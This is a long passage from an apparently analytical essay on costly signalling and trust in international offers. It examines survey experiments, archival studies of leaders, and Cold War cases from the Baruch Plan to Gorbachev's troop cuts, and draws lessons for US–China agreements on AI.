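Signalling theory predicts that a costly concession will persuade people whom words do not. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, tested whether it persuades everyone equally. They ran two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted inspections and limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The people who least needed reassurance revised their beliefs most, so costly signals drove opinions further apart.

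Kertzer and colleagues explain this as motivated scepticism: people accept evidence that fits their outlook and look for faults in evidence that doesn't. A hawk can easily find fault with an Iranian concession, because Iran could be giving up something it no longer needs or has secretly kept elsewhere.

Some of this divergence could happen without any bias. In the table, a hawk and a dove agree completely about how strong the evidence is, but the hawk starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the rival is a security seeker, while the dove starts at 50 percent.

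| Evidence | Hawk's trust | Dove's trust | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any signal | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| A concession 4 times as likely from a security seeker | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| A concession 100 times as likely from a security seeker | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

A moderately strong concession widens the gap between the hawk and the dove even though both have reasoned correctly. The result depends on where people begin, since a dove who had started at 0.80 would have moved less than the hawk. Few Americans trusted Iran in 2015, and even the doves probably started low enough to move a lot. The Iran experiments show clearly that a costly signal can fail with the people it most needs to reach, but they are weaker evidence that those people were reasoning badly.

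The two explanations predict different responses to very strong evidence. An overwhelming concession should persuade hawks who merely start with less trust in the rival, but motivated sceptics will play down the evidence to fit their conclusion. It is therefore useful to ask sceptics which concession would convince them, but only before the rival makes one.

A record of keeping promises may not settle the matter either. Contributors to the political science blog Duck of Minerva, drawing on another work by Jervis, point out that some observers care much more than others about whether a country has kept its past commitments. This depends on whether they think events in one area are evidence about events in another. To someone who thinks they aren't, a rival that honours a trade agreement has shown nothing about how it would behave in a pause on AI development.

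### Whom leaders believe

Most of these experiments used members of the public, who have little information and no responsibility for the outcome. Archives give a better view of officials. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used government records to study how British leaders judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s, how the Carter administration judged the Soviet Union, and how Reagan's second administration judged it under Gorbachev. She compared what leaders and their closest advisers paid attention to with what their intelligence services focused on.

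The leaders relied heavily on personal impressions, especially from private meetings, and on information that fitted their existing theories. The intelligence services concentrated on military strength, which they had the staff and methods to measure. Neither group simply followed signalling theory, which recommends ranking the other side's actions by how much that side sacrificed or risked to take them. Advisers in the same government could also disagree about the same events. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw Soviet activity in Africa as evidence of expansionism, while his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, did not.

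Meetings can mislead as well as inform. Reagan came to trust Gorbachev partly through talking to him, and that trust looks well placed in hindsight. Neville Chamberlain came home from his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 believing, wrongly, that Hitler would keep his word. The theory's advice to watch for actions that require sacrifice is reasonable, because a skilled liar does well in conversation.

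A rival in AI therefore has at least two audiences. A friendly summit may persuade a president but not the analysts, because the other side still has the same chips and data centres. Analysts might be impressed if the other side left a training cluster idle, but a president who thinks the other government is dishonest may take little notice.

Officials usually judge offers in groups. Kertzer describes a large experiment in which groups made higher initial estimates of an adversary's resolve, or willingness to stand firm, than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when they received new information. Resolve differs from sincerity, so the result applies to cooperative offers only by analogy. But if first impressions matter as much when groups judge sincerity, an offer is unlikely to succeed once a group has settled on its view of the rival.

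Some direct evidence on politicians comes from an experiment by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon (2018) on members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Costly signals raised the politicians' estimates of an adversary's resolve, much as they did for ordinary citizens. The politicians' responses varied more with their general outlook on foreign policy than with their military or political experience. Kertzer (2022) compared about 160 experimental treatments given to both elites and the public, and found that the two groups usually responded in similar ways.

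Officials therefore probably read concessions through their existing beliefs, as the public does, but the size of the discount is much less certain. The 44 percent in the Gorbachev survey comes from pedestrians hearing about a plan for the first time. An arms negotiator would know the terms well enough to rely less on the author's name to judge them, but might also have spent a career learning to distrust that author. The surveys don't show which of these opposing influences is stronger.

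### What is known about AI proposals

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have shown Americans or Chinese people the same AI proposal under different authors' names, as Stillinger and her colleagues did with a proposal on nuclear weapons. Researchers have asked related questions. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in June whether the United States or China is ahead in AI and how much it matters to lead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people whether their country should work with others on global problems even if that meant giving up some sovereignty. A respondent could say yes and still reject any plan from Beijing.

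Americans' answers depend a good deal on the question. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports a strong wish to stay ahead of China. But in a poll described in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026), most of the 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation of AI even if it might let China take the lead. These voters were accepting a risk from rules made at home, which is easier than accepting a restriction China has suggested.

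People's behaviour is less hostile than their opinions. RAND also notes that after DeepSeek released its model in January 2025, its chat app became the most downloaded in both Apple's and Google's stores. People who would distrust a Chinese treaty proposal may happily use a Chinese product, perhaps because they can try it themselves and delete it if they don't like it.

In an earlier survey experiment, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Americans read different messages about an AI arms race with China. Most of the messages did little to change their preferences, but one led to a 27 percent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

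There is even less evidence on China. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports on a survey of 2,506 people between October 2025 and January 2026. Respondents expected Washington to treat China as an equal trading partner, and supported retaliation against new export sanctions even if it hurt China's own economy. The survey was about trade, but it suggests that the manner of an American offer could matter as much as its content. Bland and Ross (2008), in *Relational Barriers*, observed something similar during peace work in Northern Ireland and with Israelis and Palestinians. The weaker side tended to respond coolly to a one-sided concession from the stronger side, even when it was an improvement, because accepting it felt humiliating. This observation comes from experience rather than an experiment, and China would not call itself the weaker side.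 But it is behind in compute, and Washington's permission to buy a chip could easily feel like a favour from above.

The closest recent test, described in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), simulated a group of advisers and their leader discussing a trade agreement that China had supposedly drafted. The proposal included lower tariffs on both sides, intellectual property protection, currency changes and a United Nations watchdog. The advisers first raised China's record on transparency and enforcement, and asked what would guarantee that it kept its promises. They might have asked the same of any trading partner, so one session can't show how much China's name affected their response.

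But the group did not reject the proposal outright. Over several rounds it worked out a phased agreement in which tariffs would fall only as China met milestones that others could verify, and some advisers wanted tariffs to return automatically if China broke the terms. Negotiators who distrust the author of a proposal can rewrite it, whereas the pedestrians in the 1980s could only say whom Gorbachev's plan would favour.

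## Which Cold War offers were rejected as tricks, and why?

The pedestrians who distrusted Gorbachev's plan couldn't find out what he wanted from it. Historians sometimes can, because governments eventually release their papers. They can then compare what one side called an offer with what the other side was saying about it in private. Five offers that Washington or Moscow turned down between 1946 and 1987 left enough records for this comparison, though in one case the records have mostly added to historians' disagreements.

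### Inspection first, disarmament later

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, the financier who was President Truman's delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed international control of atomic energy, with inspectors. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, he wanted "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the whole system was working. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, an earlier American draft had relied more on openness than on punishment, and Baruch toughened the plan late in the process.

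Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban on nuclear weapons first and discussion of how to enforce it afterwards. Each side's plan required the other to give up its main protection first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have let in inspectors and abandoned its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before discussing how to check that Moscow was not making any.

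In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the UN General Assembly that Baruch's plan was a way to keep the American nuclear monopoly. He was right about the plan's early years. The United States had tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, within weeks of Baruch's speech, and it kept building more. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Washington thought it needed the bombs because its soldiers were going home while Soviet troops threatened eastern Europe.

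But Molotov's cables to Stalin show that the terms of the plan hardly mattered. David Holloway, who analyses them in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, notes that Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Stalin also wanted to stop Washington from gaining politically from its nuclear monopoly, so it made sense to attack the American plan while offering a coherent alternative. When a scientist advising the Soviet delegation warned that Moscow seemed to oppose all inspection, Stalin took less than a month to approve a clause on inspection bodies. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

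The Americans were just as suspicious of the Soviet counter-offer. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, Smith called it "thoroughly disingenuous" and advised Washington to recapture the moral advantage with a broader proposal of its own. Both governments were partly trying to win over world opinion. The commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Moscow's veto in the Security Council kept them from taking effect. Washington therefore never had to decide whether to destroy its bombs, and whether it would have done so is unknown.

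### A united and neutral Germany

On 10 March 1952 Stalin sent the United States, Britain and France a note proposing a peace treaty with a reunited Germany that would join neither bloc. West Germany was then preparing to enter a western European defence pact, and the Western powers saw the note as a ruse to keep it out, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *A missed chance for reunification?*. They replied that free elections throughout Germany had to come first.

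A second Soviet note, in April, seemed to leave room for elections. Kurt Schumacher, who led the West German opposition, wanted the government to find out whether it did, since even failed talks would prove that West Germany had tried. In June, after signing the defence pact, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer said that no Soviet offer could make him break with the West. American officials were focused more on the West German public than on Moscow. McCloy (1952), in *Three Telegrams from U.S. High Commissioner John McCloy*, reported two days after the note that the German reaction was "gratifyingly level-headed".

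The historian Rolf Steininger later argued that the West missed a real chance of German reunification by refusing to test Stalin's offer of March 1952. Gerhard Wettig thought that Stalin did not want an agreement and was trying to turn West Germans against rearmament. The Soviet archives did not end the dispute, and Loth, Graml and Wettig (2002) disagree within a single volume, *Die Stalin-Note vom 10. März 1952*. Wilfried Loth studied how Soviet foreign ministry officials repeatedly redrafted the note and concluded that Stalin meant what he proposed. Ruggenthaler, in *Wielki blef Stalina* ("Stalin's big bluff"), examined the files of the Soviet leadership and concluded that the note was a manoeuvre against West German rearmament.

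They may both have read their files correctly. Diplomats can draft a peace proposal in earnest while the man who ordered it wants it for another purpose, so papers from nearer the top deserve more weight, and Ruggenthaler's reading seems more likely. A secret Soviet memorandum also fits it. Turginov (1953), in *On the Western Powers' Policy regarding the German Question*, said the note had created "serious difficulties" for American plans to arm West Germany. But a sincere offer would have caused the same difficulties. Moscow had good reason to want West Germany out of a hostile alliance, whether through a real treaty or through months of pointless talks, and in the spring of 1952 an offer meant to achieve either would have looked the same.

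One Russian historian who worked in the presidential archive concluded that no documents revealing Stalin's true motives exist, though he had seen only a few of the relevant files. The argument probably continues partly because of the stakes. As Ruggenthaler puts it, if the offer was serious, the Western powers bear part of the blame for Germany's continued division.

### Permission to look

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. He had kept the plan, which became known as Open Skies, a surprise. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called it an espionage plot.

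Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal for mutual aerial inspection was meant to gather intelligence. According to *Open Skies*, a study of the proposal and its later revival, Eisenhower's side wanted to test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament and, if it accepted, to reduce the secrecy around its military. The terms were equal, but the United States would have learned more. The Soviet Union could already learn a great deal about American forces from newspapers, maps and hearings in Congress, while Washington knew very little about Soviet bases. The United States was also secretly building the U-2, a spy plane designed to fly above Soviet defences, which first flew over the Soviet Union, without permission, in July 1956.

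In September 1955 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, raised several other objections in a letter to Eisenhower. The Americans offered in October to extend the flights to other countries, which would have opened American bases overseas to inspection, but Moscow still refused. It was hiding how far behind it was in long-range missiles, which aerial photographs would have shown. According to the State Department's history of the U-2 affair, Khrushchev was making large claims about these missiles while refusing any inspection.

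Open Skies was a poor test of Soviet intentions, because a frightened government hiding its weakness would refuse it as readily as an aggressor hiding its preparations. But Khrushchev's secrecy also hurt the Soviet Union. In the late 1950s many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour, and the United States built more missiles partly because of that belief. Accepting the offer would have exposed the Soviet bluff, but it might also have spared the Soviet Union some of the arms race that the bluff encouraged. Khrushchev may therefore have been wrong to refuse, even though he had correctly identified the offer's purpose. NATO and former Warsaw Pact countries signed an Open Skies treaty in 1992, when Moscow had much less reason to conceal its strength.

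### Eighteen months without a test

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times, despite doubts in his own military, and did not resume testing until February 1987. The United States carried out more than twenty tests in the meantime.

He also let foreigners check. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. American scientists were taking readings there by that summer. Their stations could help confirm that Moscow had really stopped testing, and allowing them broke with the decades of Soviet refusals that had met Baruch and Eisenhower. But after the moratorium ended, the scientists had to switch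 off their instruments during Soviet tests.

Washington declined to join the Soviet halt in nuclear testing. Before the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Secretary of State George Shultz told President Reagan that they would convince Gorbachev of the wisdom of the American "step-by-step approach", according to the Arms Control Association's *Reykjavik*. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for 12 October records Reagan telling Gorbachev that the American attitude was "once burned twice shy". Reagan said that Moscow had ended an earlier moratorium in 1961 with a huge series of tests that it had been preparing all along, and that it had largely finished modernising its weapons before announcing the new halt.

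These doubts were reasonable. A country that has just finished testing its new warheads gives up little by pausing, so an exploiter could have made the same gesture. The doubts were stronger in August 1985 than at the end of 1986, because a finished round of modernisation explains a pause of a few months more easily than an eighteen-month pause during which the other side kept testing. Reagan also overstated the parallel with 1961. President Eisenhower had announced at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound by the earlier moratorium, and Khrushchev, not Gorbachev, was the Soviet leader who broke it.

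Private Soviet papers support the view that Gorbachev was sincere, at least about his larger aim. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), a collection of declassified documents from both sides, describes him telling his own negotiators several times on 4 October 1986, with no foreign audience present, that his ultimate goal was to eliminate nuclear weapons. The collection also includes an American briefing paper, written the same day, with a prediction that he would be coy at the summit, but he arrived with an offer to halve strategic weapons.

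The Americans also refused because they wanted to go on testing, whether or not Gorbachev was honest. Reagan told him that neither a moratorium nor a complete ban was "in the cards for the foreseeable future", and that a complete ban would have to follow cuts in the weapons themselves. At Reykjavik Gorbachev proposed talks on a total ban during which both sides could keep testing and discuss American concerns first. Reagan was willing to name an end to testing as the ultimate goal, and even offered to move that sentence to the top of the text. Gorbachev still suspected that the American wording would let the talks drag on forever. Seismometers could show that the Soviet Union had stopped testing, but that could not settle the disagreement while Washington wanted to continue.

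### A shield for both sides

The best-documented refusal happened at the same summit. In 1983 Reagan had started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. Soviet leaders feared that a country with such a shield could strike first and then block whatever its damaged enemy fired back. The 1972 ABM Treaty strictly limited missile defences for this reason, and Gorbachev wanted both sides to promise to stay in it for ten years while they cut their missiles.

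Reagan responded to this fear by offering a treaty that would commit the United States to share the benefits of strategic defence as the two countries eliminated their ballistic missiles, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 11 October. Gorbachev replied that he could not take this seriously. He said the Americans would not give the Soviet Union oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories", and that sharing their most advanced technology would amount to a second American Revolution. Reagan said he would give up the project if he thought others would not receive its benefits. Gorbachev said he doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained.

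Reagan repeated the offer the next day. In the American account of the final session, the State Department's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986), he says the United States will make the defence available to Moscow if Moscow wants it. In the Soviet version, FBIS's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks* (1993), a US government translation, he is ready to hand over the results of the research. By then the two had come close to agreeing to abolish all their nuclear weapons within ten years. The talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted SDI testing confined to laboratories and Reagan refused. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks* records Gorbachev's objection that testing a space defence while the Soviet Union destroyed its missiles would create "nervousness, a lack of trust". Georgy Arbatov, one of Gorbachev's advisers,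 had told the American negotiators during the night that their position required "an exceptional level of trust".

Reagan seems to have meant the offer. Savranskaya and Blanton call it apparently sincere, and he was still arguing for it in private months later. But his government had reservations. In July 1986 his national security adviser, John Poindexter, sent him the results of a study of one scheme, in which the two countries would jointly control defences in space. Poindexter reported in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* that this could let Moscow secretly disable the system or learn how to defeat it. He also listed conditions that any other scheme would have to meet, including consistency with American policy on technology transfer. That policy included the sort of restrictions Gorbachev later complained about at Reykjavik.

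The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* record Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger saying in early 1987 that the idea of sharing SDI had "always scared the pants off some". He argued that Washington could withdraw the Reykjavik proposal because Moscow had not accepted it. Shultz reminded the group that they were offering to share "the benefits of SDI, not the technology". He meant that everyone would benefit from a world without ballistic missiles, which was much less than Reagan had offered in the talks. When Weinberger asked whether the United States would wait for Soviet agreement before going ahead with an internationally shared system, even Reagan answered "Hell no!"

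Savranskaya and Blanton ask what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted. Washington would then have been under pressure to deliver, probably against fury from its own military. It's a fair question, but the offer to share was tied to SDI, a programme Gorbachev wanted to restrain. The previous June, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Shultz had described the key aim as how to "lock in SDI" for later administrations. By accepting, Gorbachev would have endorsed the shield immediately in exchange for a promise that a future president would have had to keep.

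### Where the suspicion was justified

The table compares the offers on four points that a receiver could have checked at the time.

| Offer | Who had to move first | Who was ahead | Could the giver take it back? | Giver's conflicting conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Soviet Union | United States, the only nuclear power | Yes, it kept its bombs until the end | Testing and building bombs |
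| Stalin's note, 1952 | The West, by delaying the defence pact | West in atomic weapons, Moscow in troops in Europe | Yes, at any time during talks | Communist rule without free elections in East Germany |
| Open Skies, 1955 | Both together, but Moscow had more to reveal | United States | Flights could stop, but each side would keep its photographs | Secretly building a spy plane |
| Test moratorium, 1985–87 | Soviet Union, which had already stopped | Disputed; Reagan said Moscow | Yes, and Moscow did | The broken moratorium of 1961 |
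| Sharing SDI, 1986 | Soviet Union, by accepting SDI | United States | Yes, before it had shared anything | Export bans on much simpler technology |

Gorbachev's suspicion of the SDI offer was the best justified. He misjudged Reagan, but he was right that the United States was unlikely to share the technology. Molotov was right about the order of steps in the Baruch Plan, and Khrushchev was right that Open Skies was a way to gather intelligence. Washington's distrust of the test moratorium was sensible at first but mostly mistaken by late 1986. The Western powers were probably right to distrust Stalin's note, but historians still can't be sure.

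The most useful clue to an offer's sincerity was how the side making it had recently behaved in other dealings. Gorbachev reasoned that a government that would not sell him milk factories would not give him space weapons, and he could check that without knowing anything about Reagan's character. His reasoning was sound because the officials and laws that blocked the small exports would also have had to approve the large one. An American offer to share advanced AI methods would meet the same objection for as long as Washington restricts chip exports. Reagan's memory of 1961 was a worse guide because it concerned a different Soviet leader twenty-five years earlier.

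Almost every country that made an offer could later have gone back on it. This was most dangerous to the receiver when it had to give up something it could not take back. The Soviet Union would have done so by destroying missiles in exchange for a promise, or by letting the Americans photograph its bases, because the Americans would have kept what they learned. Offers from the side that was ahead were especially open to this complaint. Baruch's plan would have kept the United States ahead until the plan's last stage, and Reagan's would have left the Soviet Union relying on American goodwill once it had given up most of its missiles.

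Moving first did not guarantee that an offer would be believed, either. Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing first, at some sacrifice, and accepted foreign instruments near his test site, but Washington still refused to stop. Reassurance could do little because several of these leaders wanted something that even an honest offer would have taken from them. Stalin wanted his own bomb, Adenauer wanted West Germany tied to the West, and Reagan wanted to continue testing. Each had real grounds for suspicion, but would very probably have refused even an offer he trusted.

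## Which Cold War offers were believed, and why?

Most of the governments whose offers failed had asked a rival to sign something or to move first. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that a government should instead start acting on its own, in small steps, and decide how far to go based on the rival's behaviour. Three Cold War episodes roughly fit his method, and in each the other side came to believe at least part of what it had doubted.

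### Osgood's procedure

Osgood called the method GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. A government first announces a small friendly step as part of a policy of reducing tension. It invites the rival to do something in return, but carries out the step on schedule whether or not the rival agrees. It keeps taking such steps for a considerable time, even if the rival does nothing at first or a quarrel breaks out somewhere else.

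If the rival responds, the next step can carry more risk; otherwise the steps stay small. Under Osgood's rules, which Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprinted, the steps should come from science, trade and law as well as arms, and the rival should not be able to predict the next one. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), each step must be small and reversible enough to keep the country taking it safe, but large enough to convince the adversary that something has changed.

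Those two requirements conflict. A step that a sincere government can safely undo is also one that an exploiter can take at little risk, so one such step proves little. Osgood relied on repetition. In the worked example from the section on rational suspicion, a government with trust of 0.3 needed 0.625 before it should accept an offer, and one low-risk offer raised its trust only to 0.36. Five such offers in a row would raise it to 0.64, provided each was separate evidence. But an exploiter who had planned a long deception would make all five, so the fifth would add no evidence beyond the first. This is a good reason for Osgood's rules about variety and growing risk. A deceiver can repeat one low-risk gesture for years, but would find it harder to keep up many different ones as the risk grew.

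### Leaving Austria

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France each occupied part of Austria and part of Germany. When Stalin died in March 1953, his successors began to talk about peace. President Eisenhower responded in a speech on 16 April by asking for deeds, including a treaty that would take Soviet troops out of Austria. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021), a study of nine Soviet attempts to reassure Washington, reports that Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, called Austria the clearest test of Soviet intentions next to Korea.

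For nearly two years Moscow seemed to be failing the test. At the Berlin conference in early 1954, Molotov refused to settle Austria's future before Germany's, and the American embassy in Vienna concluded that Soviet troops would stay indefinitely. In February 1955 Molotov announced that Moscow was willing to negotiate. Austria's chancellor went to Moscow in April, and the Soviet government gave way on all the disputed points. The occupying powers signed the Austrian State Treaty on 15 May. The foreign troops then left, including 45,000 Soviet soldiers by the count in Time's *Austria Mission to Moscow*, and Austria declared itself neutral in October.

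Larson (1987), in *Crisis prevention and the Austrian State Treaty*, draws on Osgood and on psychological research into how people explain each other's behaviour. That research suggests why the Soviet withdrawal from Austria could persuade when words had not. Observers learn little about someone from an act that would have suited him whatever he was like. The new Soviet leaders gave up nothing by talking of peace in 1953. When they withdrew, they lost a military position in central Europe and a bargaining chip over Germany, reversed a policy of Stalin's that they had defended a year earlier, and could have returned only by invading.

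The Soviets got a summit with Eisenhower by agreeing to withdraw from Austria. Dulles had made an Austrian treaty a condition for the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *When the Soviets Want Yes*, and the leaders met in Geneva in July 1955.

But the treaty did much less to change American opinion of Soviet intentions. Eisenhower told his National Security Council in April that Germany was "the real target". Dulles thought Soviet weakness had forced the concession, and Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw no real evidence of a change in Soviet attitude. In 1950 the Joint Chiefs had described Austria as an important link in the defence of Europe, but Bowen finds that once the Soviets agreed to leave, American officials stopped considering what Moscow was giving up. Eisenhower had said in advance that signing the treaty would show Soviet sincerity, yet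 he still discounted it when it happened.

The sceptics were partly right. Khrushchev did hope that leaving Austria would open talks on Germany, and Mueller's *A Good Example of Peaceful Coexistence?* describes how Moscow later used Austria to promote neutrality to other Western countries. But the offer was more than bait. Bischof (1992), in *The Anglo-American Powers and Austrian Neutrality, 1953–1955*, notes that Moscow signed even though West Germany had just joined NATO, which the bait would have been meant to prevent. Khrushchev also told the Communist Party's Central Committee that July that keeping troops in Vienna made sense only for someone who wanted war. He was attacking Molotov at the time, so he may have exaggerated, but he was not speaking to an American audience.

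### A halt to tests in the air

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy said in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production. Within ten days of the speech the two governments had agreed on a telegraph "hotline" between their capitals. In August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Both superpowers later reduced their production of material for nuclear weapons, their defence budgets and their troops in Central Europe.

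It is uncertain whether Kennedy was following Osgood. According to the Belfer Center article, he was familiar with Osgood's book, published the year before the speech. But his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said in the 1980s that he himself had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. If Bundy was right, the episode shows that one friendly step can start a sequence, but it doesn't test Osgood's whole procedure.

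Kennedy's halt also gave up little. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November and could have resumed them. By the reasoning Reagan later used against Gorbachev's test moratorium, Khrushchev should have ignored the offer. But he had less reason for suspicion, because he wanted a treaty too, and Kennedy announced in the same speech that talks on one would soon begin in Moscow. Each side could also detect the other's atmospheric explosions from outside its borders. Underground tests were harder to identify, and the two governments disagreed about how many inspections a ban on them would need, so they left those tests out and agreed on a ban that required little trust.

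The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who called the episode "the Kennedy experiment", thought that it slowed in the autumn because it was working. Hopes in the West had risen higher than the administration wanted, West Germany was objecting bitterly, and an election year was approaching. Moscow had also begun to offer its own steps, so Washington had to match them or spoil the mood, and it risked losing control of the pace. According to the Belfer Center article, Etzioni missed further steps under President Johnson. The thaw did not stop the build-up of long-range missiles, and in 1966 American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union was building launchers faster than expected.

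### Gorbachev's unequal cuts

In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had more of these missiles, so it destroyed 1,846 while the United States destroyed 846. Each country let the other's inspectors check the destruction.

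Some Western critics still saw the treaty as dangerous. They argued that it left the Soviet army's advantage in Europe intact while removing weapons that had deterred it from attacking. Gorbachev answered them at the United Nations on 7 December 1988, when he announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 men, about 240,000 of them in Europe, without asking for anything in return. Bowen notes that the cuts were 20 percent larger than the most the West had demanded in years of talks. About 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire. An invader needs such forces much more than a defender does, so removing them was better evidence of Soviet plans than an equal cut in infantry would have been.

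Gorbachev and his advisers designed the speech as a signal. Georgy Arbatov, who had been at Reykjavik, had told Gorbachev in June that acting alone would help show Western publics what Moscow really intended. Gorbachev wanted to publish exact figures, but he left them out when he described the plan to the Soviet leadership, because the army and much of the Politburo opposed such cuts. The offer astonished American analysts. Douglas MacEachin of the CIA told senators that people would have called his office crazy if it had predicted the offer a week earlier. The office had struggled to get others to consider a possible cut of 50,000 or 60,000 troops.

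George H. W. Bush, who became president in January 1989, still held back. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said publicly that month that Gorbachev was interested in "making trouble within the Western alliance" and that he thought a peace offensive was the best way to do it. In May Bush said that Moscow could not simply declare a new relationship but had to earn it. In a September directive, he asked for changes in the Soviet military that its leaders could reverse only at great cost, in effect a costly signal.

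Many of the doubters accepted that Gorbachev meant well but feared that his generals or party rivals would remove him and undo what he had done. Bowen argues that Washington recognises a signal as genuine when it sees the sender risking his own political position, and that it understood the 1988 speech this way. But the same risk made Gorbachev's survival doubtful. A government that fully believes a rival leader may still expect his country to cheat under the next one.

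In October 1989 American intelligence confirmed that Soviet forces were leaving eastern Europe as promised, but added that most of what the Soviets were doing made military sense, which gave sceptics a reason to discount the withdrawals. The larger change came that autumn, when communist governments began to fall across eastern Europe and the Soviet army did not intervene. Bowen dates the change in Bush's view to his meeting with Gorbachev at Malta in early December, where Bush became convinced that Moscow was unlikely to use force against the new movements or German reunification. The two men had already met in New York on the day of the UN speech, but Bowen finds no evidence that that meeting had any effect of its own. The Malta meeting probably persuaded Bush because Gorbachev had by then let go of allies that an expansionist leader would have fought to keep.

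By then trusting Gorbachev had also become less dangerous, because the Soviet economy was failing and he badly needed Western money. In the terms of the worked example, Bush's trust rose while the threshold for acting on it fell. It is unclear from the record which mattered more.

### Testing the explanations

A fourth case helps separate the possible causes. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 1.2 million men, more than twice as many as Gorbachev did. Washington understood that he wanted to relax tension, but thought the cut did little to reduce the Soviet threat because he was concentrating on long-range missiles. He stopped the reductions in 1961 during a crisis over Berlin.

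| | Austria, 1955 | Soviet troop cut, 1960 | American test halt, 1963 | Gorbachev, 1987–89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the sender | High | Moderate, since missiles replaced men | Low | High |
| Hard to reverse? | Yes, short of invasion | No, and Khrushchev did reverse it | No | Missiles yes, troops partly |
| Visible from outside? | Yes | Troops partly, missiles hardly | Yes | Yes, with inspectors for missiles |
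| Part of a series? | Yes, briefly | Yes, but mixed with threats over Berlin | Yes, for some months | Yes, for years |
| New leader? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Economic need | Some | Some | Little | Severe |
| Result | Treaty and summit, little trust | Little | Treaty and a short thaw | Trust, slowly |

Whether a Cold War offer was believed depended more on whether it addressed what the other side feared than on how much the offering side gave up. Kennedy gave up almost nothing and got a treaty. Khrushchev dismissed hundreds of thousands of soldiers and got little, because by 1960 Washington feared Soviet missiles more than Soviet infantry. Gorbachev's cuts were more convincing because they reduced the forces NATO expected to face in an invasion.

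All three successes had *ease of observation*, which suggests that it's close to necessary. It was not sufficient, since Washington kept testing even with American seismometers near the Soviet test site. *Irreversibility* was not common to all three, because Kennedy's halt could be reversed. It became important in 1989, when Bush's advisers thought that somebody else might soon be running the Soviet Union.

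*Repetition* helped Gorbachev. Khrushchev had also announced several troop cuts in the 1950s, but he combined them with threats to West Berlin, so the series did not look friendly. The political scientist William Wohlforth, whom Bowen quotes, was struck by how many gestures Moscow had to make in the 1980s and how few Washington did.

A *change of leader* explains the timing of some offers, since Khrushchev and Gorbachev each abandoned an inherited policy that was no longer working. It does not by itself explain which offers were believed. Washington dismissed the overtures of Stalin's first successors as propaganda, and Kennedy and Khrushchev had already faced each other for more than two years when they made their bargain.

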